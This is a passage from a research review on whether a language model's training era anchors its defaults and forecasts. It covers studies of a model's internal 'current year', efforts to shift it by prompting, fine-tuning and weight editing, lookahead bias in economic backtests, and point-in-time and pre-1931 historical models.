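Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, offer one way to measure a default. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, then asked again. After a few rounds, the starting age stops mattering, and the answers settle into the distribution of lifespans that GPT-4 assumes before it is told an age. In a separate task about cause and effect, a default recovered this way matched GPT-4's judgments better than a flat one on three of four measures, mostly by small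 margins.

The prior weight also probably varies within a single model. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models by giving them false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the fact. On average the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time, and larger models did so more often. Rewording the question changed that share by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. Replacing the false statement with a coherent passage that supported it made every model more likely to give the answer in the prompt.

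These figures show that one prompt format cannot establish how much weight a model gives its prior. They don't measure anchoring, because a model is right to reject London as the capital of Poland.

Models can also resist true information. In *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), models had to work out how new Korean words had been formed, with or without the correct definition. Across 13 commercial models, the definition raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for words from before a model's cutoff and by 10.8 points for later words. With definitions, accuracy was slightly higher on the later words (59.3% against 57.2%). Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word resists correction. This is close to what the formative-years account predicts, although the older and newer words also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

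### How far the comparison with human cohorts holds

People live through one stretch of history and read about the rest, whereas a model reads about all of it, including the inflation of the 1970s. The nearest equivalent to a person's limited experience is a model pretrained only on historical text, such as the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). The study of the Federal Reserve's committee suggests that lived experience still shapes people's beliefs even when they know the historical record. A model has no lived experience, so if its training window acts like formative years, the cause must be something else, such as the amount of text.

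Under Malmendier and Nagel's learning rule, each new figure changes an older person's beliefs less than a younger person's. A finished model does not age in this way because its weights stay fixed, so a report should affect its answers as much in its last month of use as in its first. Researchers can therefore ask an unchanged model the same question with news from different years, an advantage over surveying people. Comparing models from different training windows is harder, because developers usually change the size, the data and the post-training at the same time.

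Post-training has no close human equivalent. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral-3 family, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the version trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 5 points in the version trained to reason. Two models with the same training window could therefore have quite different prior weights.

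People's expectations give recent years the most weight, but training text is spread over time differently. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff in December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. Dhingra and colleagues, however, expect web collections to contain more recent documents than old ones, because the web keeps growing and people update old pages. Both can be true, since a page from 2022 may discuss 2008. A model's default assumption about inflation probably depends more on the years the text describes than on when people wrote it.

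Coverage is also uneven between countries. *TiEBe* (2025) counted the events in Wikipedia's yearly pages for each country from 2015 to 2025 and found many times more for the US and the UK than for the average country. A model's sense of normal conditions may therefore partly reflect conditions in those two countries.

The thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff also shows in vocabulary. Kim and colleagues found that five models could define only 13% to 30% of the new Korean words from their own cutoff year. Hossain and colleagues found that in three of their four models, conflicts between old and new office-holders were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. They link this pattern to the models' cutoffs, but the evidence is only a correlation.

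The toy case shows how thin coverage of recent years could lower a default. Suppose the years at 6% are the last ones before the cutoff, and only half of the text that will eventually be written about them exists so far. The high-inflation share of the text then falls from 30% to 15/85, or 17.6%, and the default falls from 3.2% to 2.7%. The model gives those years less weight, whereas a person who had just lived through them would give them extra weight. The human comparison therefore supports the general idea that a learner's history shapes its expectations, but the weights people give to particular years do not carry over to models.

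### Questions that divide the accounts

**Do models from different training windows converge when they read the same news?** Suppose one model has a default of 3.2% and another, trained mostly on high-inflation years, has a default of 5.2%. If both have the same prior weight and interpret the news alike, the evidence cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the other:

difference in forecasts = w × difference in defaults

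A gap of 1.4 points would imply w = 0.7, and a gap of 0.6 would imply w = 0.3. Researchers could measure w this way without agreeing on what the news implies, but they would still need a separate standard for how much weight is reasonable.

If a model's training era causes its forecast errors, their direction should depend on the training window. A model trained on data from low-inflation years should forecast too little inflation after a rise, and one trained on data from high-inflation years should forecast too much after a fall. If both models forecast too little inflation, the more likely cause is general caution or a tendency to repeat professional forecasts.

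Anchoring is the error that remains when the prompt states the date and supplies recent news strong enough that a careful forecaster would have revised their view more than the model did. An error that disappears once the prompt includes either the date or the news is not anchoring.

Most of the evidence that a date can correct a model comes from questions with one right answer for each year, such as which club a footballer plays for. For these questions, stating the year can select an answer the model has stored. Expectations, such as what counts as a normal interest rate or how long high inflation usually lasts, may work differently. The information behind them is spread across a great many documents, so there may be no single stored answer for the date to select.

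## Where in time models place themselves, and what can move them

The conditional-prediction account relies partly on a stated date, so it matters how much a date in the prompt affects a model. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured which year a model treats as the present before and after telling it a different year, using both the tense of its verbs and its answer when asked for the year. In the small open models they studied most closely, a date in the prompt changed the answer but hardly changed the verb tenses.

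### Reading the year from a verb

The tense test gives a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past tense. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2030 there is an election". The year at which the balance tips is the associative current year:

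associative current year = first year y for which p(past | y) < p(present or future | y)

If a model continues "In 2022 there" with "was" and "In 2023 there" with "will", its "tense year" is 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried six other openings and twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and found the same shift in tense.

Across 13 base models with known cutoffs, the tense year missed the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from "Dated Data". The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because the version of Wikipedia a model knows best is often older than its cutoff.

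The average error is also less impressive than it looks, because the 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 for five and 2023 for eight. Guessing 2023 for every model would have given an average error of 1.15 years. The test did separate the two groups, though, with estimates of 2019 or 2020 for every model in the first group and 2021 to 2024 for the second. Adding a month to the opening lowered the average error to 0.75 years, but put the larger OLMo 2 model in January 2029, five years too late.

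Eight of the 13 tense years fall before the cutoff year and only one falls after it, probably because the training data contains little text about the last months before a cutoff. Most past-tense writing about 2022 is written after the year ends, so 2022 can still look like the present in training data that stops in 2023.

A tense year close to the cutoff is not evidence against anchoring, because the test compares past and future mentions of one year at a time. A model could learn mostly from text about the 2010s, expect 2010s conditions, and still have a tense year of 2022.

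Researchers can trace where OLMo 2's tense year comes from because its developer publishes the training text. Pretraining had two stages, the first on a large general web collection and the second on a smaller curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of both collections, then applied the same tipping-point rule to the raw counts.

| | First stage | Second stage |
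|---|---|---|
| Tense year of OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| Tense year of OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Tipping point in counts of "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Tipping point in counts of a year and a verb in one sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

(1B and 7B are model sizes in billions of weights, or parameters.) The tense year moved when the pretraining text changed, then stayed roughly the same throughout post-training. This is good evidence that it comes from the pretraining text, although the study did not include retraining a model on text with altered tenses to confirm it.

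### Asking for the year

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" For base models, they used openings such as "Today, the year is".

Before post-training, the two OLMo 2 models did not consistently place themselves in any one year. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and the larger model's averaged 2016. Both gave their chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses worked examples, both models answered 2023 for every prompt, with an average probability of 60% in the smaller model and 53% in the larger.

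Fine-tuning could have changed the models' answers by teaching them to follow instructions, or through the dates in the examples. To find out which, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model then consistently answered 2021, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make its answers agree with each other, but not to make them match the cutoff.

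Next they kept all the examples and added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. With 200 added, the model answered 2223. They tried eight such shifts, from 35 years back to 200 years forward, and the declarative year matched the target in seven cases and was off by one year in the eighth. Developers therefore influence this answer through the dates in their post-training examples, whether they intend to or not.

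### Tracing the two years inside the model

A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every piece of text, and those numbers carry what it has worked out so far. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the part of these numbers that sets the tense, using the 7B model. The method works like this:

1. Give the model two openings that call for different tenses, such as "In 1985, there" and "In 2060, there".
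2. While it processes the first, overwrite one small component of its numbers at the end of the year with the same component from the second.
3. Check whether the next verb changes from past to future.

The researchers used an algorithm to find the component that made this swap work most often on about 20,000 pairs of openings, then tested it on about 1,000 others. A single direction, in effect one number, was enough to switch the tense at layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. A randomly chosen direction had no effect. The researchers compare this to how models recall facts, with the model looking up "past" from "1985" just as it looks up "France" from "Paris".

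The swap also worked with numbers that weren't years. A component taken from the end of a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" set the tense correctly over 90% of the time in several early layers, but this stopped working in later layers. The early layers therefore seem to represent only that 1945 is a lower number than 2060, and the later layers seem to treat it as a date.

They used a cruder method for the declarative year. They switched off parts of the model, five layers and one piece of text at a time, and measured how much the probability of a year beginning "202" changed. In the tense test, switching off parts in this way had the largest effect at the year itself and at the last word, but for the direct question no location mattered consistently. The locations that mattered most changed when they replaced "current year" with "date today", or a question with an unfinished line. Often the most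 important piece of text was the first one, whatever it was, which is a known quirk of how these models direct their attention.

This supports the conclusion that the two years have different mechanisms, but less firmly than the experiments on training data do. Failing to find a consistent pathway doesn't show that there is none, and the more sensitive swapping method was never run on the declarative year. The model was also apparently the base version, whose answer to the question had not yet settled.

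### Attempts to move both years

If the two years have separate mechanisms, a method that changes one might leave the other unchanged. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on OLMo 2 1B.

The simplest method was to write "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The researchers tried all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the target year 50.7% of the time, and a model fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt gave it 94.6% of the time. But the tense year matched the target for only five of the 351 years (1.4%) in the first model and six (1.7%) in the second. The tense year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so these few matches may be coincidence.

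The other two methods change the model itself. One was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The other was weight editing, which finds the parameters that produce a particular output and alters them directly, without a full training run. They made one kind of edit to the sentence "The current year is" and another to the links between years and verb tenses. This table gives the tense year that each method produced:

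| Target year | Target in system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the declarative year | Edit to the tense year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
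| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

The first three methods moved the declarative year to within a year of each of these targets. With the last method, it stayed at 2022 or 2023, and no method moved both.

Fine-tuning seems to have nearly worked for 2029, 2041 and 2058, but a second measure makes this doubtful. Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored how well each model's tenses fitted the target over the whole range:

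error = −(1/351) · Σ log p(correct tense for year y)

A model that chose tenses by coin flip would score 0.69. The model fine-tuned towards 2041 scored 1.24 and the one fine-tuned towards 2058 scored 1.52, both worse than chance. By definition, the past tense is at least as likely as the future tense in every year before the tipping point, so most of the error must come from later years. These models must have switched to the future tense around 2040 or 2050 and then mostly returned to the past tense. Even the model that matched its 2029 target exactly scored 0.81. The edits to the tense year scored 0.10 or less, so those shifts were real.

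However, these edits had only narrow success. The editing procedure trained the model on the correct tense for 80% of the years between the old tense year and the new one, using openings such as "During 2010 she". It taught the model most of the answers directly, which is very different from changing a single underlying idea of when the present is.

Fine-tuning can also move the declarative year by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found hundreds of small, ordinary-looking datasets that made a model more likely to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Of these datasets, 85% had the same effect on all five other models tested.

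Results for newer and larger models are less tidy. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly:

| Model | Declarative year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
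| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The conclusion that prompting cannot reliably shift the tense year is fair, although the best model shifted it to exactly the right year for more than half of the targets. Two models also matched the target more often with their tense year than with their declarative year, so the sharp contrast in OLMo 2 1B does not hold for language models in general. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the tense year almost never moved in the 9B Qwen model but often did in the 2B model. Counting only exact matches also hides how far the other answers moved. A model that went from 2024 to 1990 when told the year was 1988 would count as a failure.

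Most of the targets are also dates that a real user would not enter. A model with a 2023 cutoff was trained on a lot of text about the 20th century, which is good evidence against the year being 1900. In practice, a developer states the true date, which is usually within two or three years of the cutoff. Such dates make up about 1% of the 351 targets.

### Which year's facts a model uses

Outdated facts are another sign of where a model places itself in time, and a more familiar one than verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the latest Summer Olympics or the newest British prime minister. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invalid one for the rest. The same models have tense years of 2023 and 2024.

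After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer for 25%. The test does not show whether a model had never learned the newer answer or had learned it but did not give it.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) had already separated those possibilities for an older model. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared a model's answer with the correct answer for each year and scored the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

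LLaMA-2, which has a September 2022 cutoff, matched the answers for 2019 best, and its other answers were scattered across many years. The 70B version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when Zhao and colleagues compared each response with whichever year's answer fitted it best. Much of what the model produced had been right at some point, though some of the gap comes from the scoring, because choosing the best match from 24 years gives more chances for words to overlap by luck.

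They then tried to align the model with 2022. They either added "as of year 2022" to the prompt or began it with five sample questions whose answers were correct in 2022. They also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers, choosing ones it already had some chance of getting right so that training would not simply teach it new facts. Neither these training questions nor the test questions mentioned a year. In an adaptive version, the model learned to name the latest year for which it knew an answer and then give that answer.

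| LLaMA-2 70B | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year stated, ordinary sample questions | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| Sample questions with 2022 answers, no year stated | 27.6 | 53.6 |
| Both | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the score by 62%, and the gain did not depend on how closely a test question resembled the training questions. Fine-tuning on answers from random years had no such effect. The model had therefore already learned many of the newer answers but was not giving them. Fine-tuning on 2010 answers also shifted the model back in time, multiplying its score for that year by 2.8. The model was easiest to align with 2019, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the shortage of text about the most recent years.

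The prompts worked almost as well as fine-tuning, and five recent examples worked as well without a stated year as with one. This fits the conditional-prediction account, in which any good clue to the date is enough. But even with the best method, the score for 2022 was about half the score for the best-fitting year.

*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2025) later used the same questions to test a method that takes less compute. The researchers ran a year such as "2022" through LLaMA-2, recorded the activations (the model's internal numbers), and added them to the model's activations while it answered a question with no date. This roughly matched fine-tuning. On a separate set of questions about heads of government in 2010, the 70B model scored 20.0 without a date, 55.6 with the year in the question, and up to 63.4 with the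 added activations. The results for added activations are the best from many choices of layer, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

Later work suggests that a model doesn't store its place in time as a single setting. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), by the same three researchers, broke the internal activity of three small models into thousands of separate features. Some features responded to any year, some to one particular year, and some to subjects tied to a period, such as the coronavirus pandemic. Suppressing 31 general time features in the 2B Gemma 2 model made it stop answering for the year named in the question. Amplifying about 40 features for a chosen year had a much weaker effect on questions about the "current" holder of a title. For four of the five years tested, it moved the score less than halfway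 to what the model achieved when the question named the year. The researchers suggest that the model encodes "current" redundantly, so amplifying a few features doesn't override it.

### Whether the tense year is a belief

For forecasting, it matters whether the tense year reflects a belief about the present that also shapes the model's judgments, or only a habit of grammar. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signs that a model believes a claim: it uses the claim in related tasks, it maintains the claim when challenged, and its internal representations of the claim resemble those of its genuine knowledge.

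The tense year does badly on the first sign. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which took place in 2026. The OLMo 2 models used the past tense for such future events, just as they did for events from 2010. If they had a working idea that the present was 2023, and knew when the event was due, they should have switched to the future tense. The wording may partly explain this, because "During the" usually introduces an account of something that has already happened. But the failure to name current office-holders supports the same conclusion. So far the tense year appears only when the prompt contains the year as a number.

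It does better on resistance to challenge, at least in OLMo 2, but a habit can be as hard to change as a belief. Someone who moves from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left may look the wrong way at crossings for months, despite knowing which side the cars are on. The internal evidence is also ambiguous. The tense has a clear location inside the model, but in the early layers a number from an arithmetic problem can control it.

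The declarative year doesn't look like a deep belief either. Slocum and colleagues found that facts supplied in a prompt influenced a model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Editing the weights usually changed one consequence of a fact but not the others, much as van Adrichem and colleagues found when they edited each year separately. Of the three methods, only fine-tuning on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a claim as true often produced something like genuine knowledge.

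*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a similar shallowness in the 8B Qwen 3 model. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. After fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact at the top of each document, the model treated new facts in the prompt as its own knowledge in 86% of simple tests, up from 9%. The same approach might make a model absorb today's date more fully, but it worked less well for events after the model's cutoff, and today's date always falls after it.

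The tense results may still matter for forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues see them as part of a broader pattern in which anything pretraining has built deeply into a model's language is hard to change later. A model's sense of a normal interest rate might be just as hard to shift by stating a date, which would support the formative-years account. But models also learn facts about office-holders and champions in pretraining, and a stated year or a few recent examples shifted LLaMA-2's answers about those considerably. Learning something in pretraining therefore doesn't by itself make it immovable, and nobody knows whether economic expectations behave more like verb tenses or more like facts.

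The models tested are another reason for caution. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. All have published weights, which the internal tests require, so the leading closed models of late 2026 remain untested. Van Adrichem and colleagues also did not check whether a model with an earlier tense year makes different forecasts. Their edits could test this, because they move the tense year by decades without changing the declarative year. If an edited model's forecasts stayed the same, the tense year would affect only the model's grammar.

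## How to test for an effect of the training era

Only an experiment can show whether a model's economic expectations behave more like its verb tenses or more like its facts. The obvious experiment is a backtest, in which researchers give the model the information available on some past date, ask for a forecast, and compare it with what happened. Economists have long checked ordinary forecasting methods this way, but it fails for language models because their training data usually includes what happened next.

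### Why backtests cannot settle the question

A model shows lookahead bias when it seems to forecast well because it has already read the outcome. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the name of an economic series and a past date, and asked for the figure. For some dates before its October 2023 cutoff, the model gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500 stock index. Its unemployment rates were accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. They found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

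For 98% of the quarters between 2010 and its cutoff, GPT-4o also judged correctly whether quarterly GDP growth was above 2.5%, even though the prompt told it to ignore everything after 2010. For quarters after the cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% is a rough figure because at most eight such quarters had passed when Lopez-Lira and colleagues wrote, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

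A backtest should reveal what a model would have forecast if its training had stopped on the date in question. Write θ for the model's actual weights and θₜ for the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to date t. Then

wanted forecast = f(θₜ, evidence up to t)

observed forecast = f(θ, evidence up to t)

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has seen an outcome in training, nobody can work out from its forecast what it would have predicted without that knowledge, because skill and memory can produce the same answer. Removing later information from the prompt doesn't help. In their example, a model that has read about the 2008 crisis may rate a 2007 article on housing as negative, while the same model trained only up to 2007 would have rated it as optimistic.

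This problem can either hide anchoring or create a false appearance of it. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2023 forecasts US inflation for 2021 from the figures available in December 2020. If it answers 6%, it may remember the surge, which would hide any pull from its earlier training years. If it answers 2.5%, it may be role-playing a forecaster who didn't know about the surge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that some reported biases in model forecasts could be role-play. Bybee's finding that GPT-3.5 under-reacts to news could have the same explanation, since nearly all of the newspaper articles came from before that model's cutoff in September 2021.

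Imprecise memory can also look like anchoring. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly US statistics going back to the Second World War. The model recalled inflation and unemployment closely. For GDP growth and industrial production, it followed the booms and recessions but missed many of the sharp swings between quarters. It also mixed first-published GDP figures with later revisions, even when asked for only one or the other. The researchers found suggestive evidence that data from later quarters influenced its answers about earlier ones. Errors like these smooth out unusual quarters, so a forecast that drew on them could seem anchored to normal conditions because of poor recall.

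Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably prevent a model from recognizing which company and period a text is about. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from an earnings call after a masking procedure had replaced its names, numbers, places and dates.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, took a different approach and tried to measure the bias. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Its lookahead propensity is the total probability it gives to the two definite answers:

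LAP = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, for example, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% in one day after the company announced a large government loan. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". LAP's yearly average was well above zero until the model's cutoff in December 2023 and almost zero in the year after.

Gao and colleagues then had the model forecast share prices from news headlines and estimated

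return = a + b₁ · forecast + b₂ · LAP + b₃ · (forecast × LAP)

A positive b₃ means that the forecasts predict returns better where the model has memorized more, which suggests that memorization explains part of their success. In the years before the cutoff, a rise of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about 32%. In 2024, after the cutoff, the effect disappeared. The test is an easy and useful check for contamination, but it doesn't recover the forecast that an uncontaminated model would have made.

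Researchers could test models only on events after their training cutoff, which avoids lookahead bias but leaves little to test. For the newest models of late 2026, there is only about half a year of such events, and researchers can detect anchoring only if conditions changed during those months.

### Models trained to fixed dates

The other solution is to build the missing model with weights θₜ. A point-in-time model learns only from text published before a fixed date, and finance researchers have trained several families of them. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) turned its authors' existing ChronoGPT series into chat models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and far more text.

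| | Yan and colleagues | He and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | about 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion and 4 billion |
| Yearly cutoffs | 2013–2024 | 1999–2024 | 2013–2024 |
| Training text | about 100 billion tokens per model | 70 billion tokens | up to 1 trillion tokens |
| Relation between the years | separate training runs | successive checkpoints | checkpoints of one run through text in date order |

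The cutoffs seem to hold. Yan and colleagues found a clear reversal in each model's perplexity at its cutoff date. He and colleagues gave their models a list of US presidents and asked for the next one, and no model correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. The models with cutoffs from 2003 to 2009 all answered George W. Bush for the elections of 2008, 2016 and 2020. They may have answered as if it were still their training years, or they may have just repeated a familiar name, since the lists in those prompts also included Bush.

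Researchers can also use these families to measure lookahead bias directly. Yan and colleagues had their models label about 61,000 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. For each headline, they compared a model trained only up to the previous year with the 2024 model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the part of the 2024 model's judgment that the earlier model did not share predicted a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, found that portfolios based on their point-in-time models did nearly as well as portfolios based on models that had seen the future. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, at least 54% of the performance of ordinary models survives without lookahead. They can't tell how much of the rest comes from lookahead and how much from the ordinary models' greater ability.

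Testing for an effect of the training era requires models that differ only in era, and none of the three families meets this requirement. Yan and colleagues selected text by the date a web crawler collected it. This keeps later text out of a model's training data, but the training windows of different models overlap heavily because a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. In the other two families, later checkpoints were trained on more text as well as newer text.

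To keep post-training from confounding their comparison, He and colleagues gave every model the same set of about 425,000 examples, after using GPT-4.1 to remove any that required knowledge from after 1999. Any difference between their chat models therefore comes from pretraining. Identical post-training is also unlikely to erase such differences. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models pretrained on data from the wrong period still performed worse after fine-tuning on plenty of data from the right one.

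All these models are weak by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, the chat versions of DatedGPT scored between 23% and 24%, and the chat version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23%.

### Models of the early 20th century

Models with much earlier cutoffs make the contrast between eras as large as possible. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books. Chat examples written by a modern model would bring in modern language, so post-training used only answers made up of words from a pre-1914 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

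They then measured how surprising the model found 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025:

surprise = −log₂ p(description of the event) / length in bytes

In TypewriterLM and other historical models, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, but in Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed comparatively flat across the whole period.

*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Because the measure combines unfamiliar facts with unfamiliar vocabulary, it helps show where a model's knowledge ends but reveals little about what the model expects.

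In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers describe 2026 as a world of railways and steamships, with a billion people in Europe and a ten-day passage between London and New York. They also call a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but warn that a spark could ignite animosities in Europe.

The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so a ten-day passage is more typical of the 19th century than of the last years covered by the model's training data. This is what one would expect if the bulk of the text sets a model's default, but a single answer is weak evidence. It also isn't evidence of anchoring, since nobody had told talkie anything about the years after 1930. To test for anchoring, one would have to give talkie news from the following decades and check whether it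 still predicted travel by steamship.

Some later text also leaked into Talkie's training data. Old books often carry modern introductions or footnotes, some files have the wrong date, and the filter that Levine and colleagues built to remove later material was imperfect. Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which makes its expressed doubts about a second world war hard to interpret. In a comparison of eras, leaks like these would make an old model look more modern and hide part of any real difference. Post-training added another modern influence, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers.

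Levine and colleagues trained a modern counterpart to Talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from today's web. Talkie did worse on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that much of the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from errors in scanning the old text. In a separate experiment, text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same works. The two models therefore differ in the quality of their training text as well as its era.

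One of their results favours the conditional-prediction account. Models trained only on pre-1931 text solved a few simple programming problems in Python, which was invented about sixty years later, when the prompt included worked examples. This suggests that a model trained on old text can learn something entirely new from its prompt, at least on a very small scale.

Ranke-4B, a family of models from economic historians in Zurich, is the most promising for a parallel with the "Depression babies". According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar Polish project, these 4-billion-parameter models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, a range that includes the crash of 1929. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that the models reproduce the beliefs of their period more reliably than modern models with special prompts do. They document detailed results in a public repository and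 planned to add more.

### The clean experiment

A clean test would vary the training era and keep everything else the same:

1. Train several models of one design on equal amounts of text, each up to a different cutoff, and give them all the same post-training.
2. Choose question dates later than every cutoff, so that no model can have read the outcome.
3. Ask every model the same question, stating the date and supplying the same news.
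4. Ask again with the date but without the news.

The last step measures each model's default. If two models interpret the news alike and give their priors the same weight, that weight equals the fraction of the gap between their defaults that remains after both have read the news. Researchers can calculate this without knowing what happens later, so they don't have to wait years for enough outcomes.

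It helps to keep the test period fixed and vary the training period, as *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) did, because questions from different years may not be equally hard. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends testing every combination of training and test period, since results from a single combination can mislead.

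Today's point-in-time models are weak, and a model that can't make sense of the news will fall back on its default, whatever era it comes from. Researchers should include, as a further control, questions about an invented country whose answers are stated in the supplied text, and leave out models that fail them.

Even a perfect version of this experiment has a problem of arithmetic. The gap between a model's cutoff and the question date is fixed once the other two are known. This table gives the gap in years:

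| Cutoff | Question about 2019 | Question about 2021 | Question about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2016 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2018 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Cells in the same column differ in cutoff and gap, cells in the same row differ in question date and gap, and the three cells with a gap of 5 differ in cutoff and question date. This is the age-period-cohort problem again, with the cutoff in place of birth year and the gap in place of age. If the 2014 model misjudges 2023 by more than the 2018 model does, the cause could be the conditions it learned from or the longer time since its training text ended.

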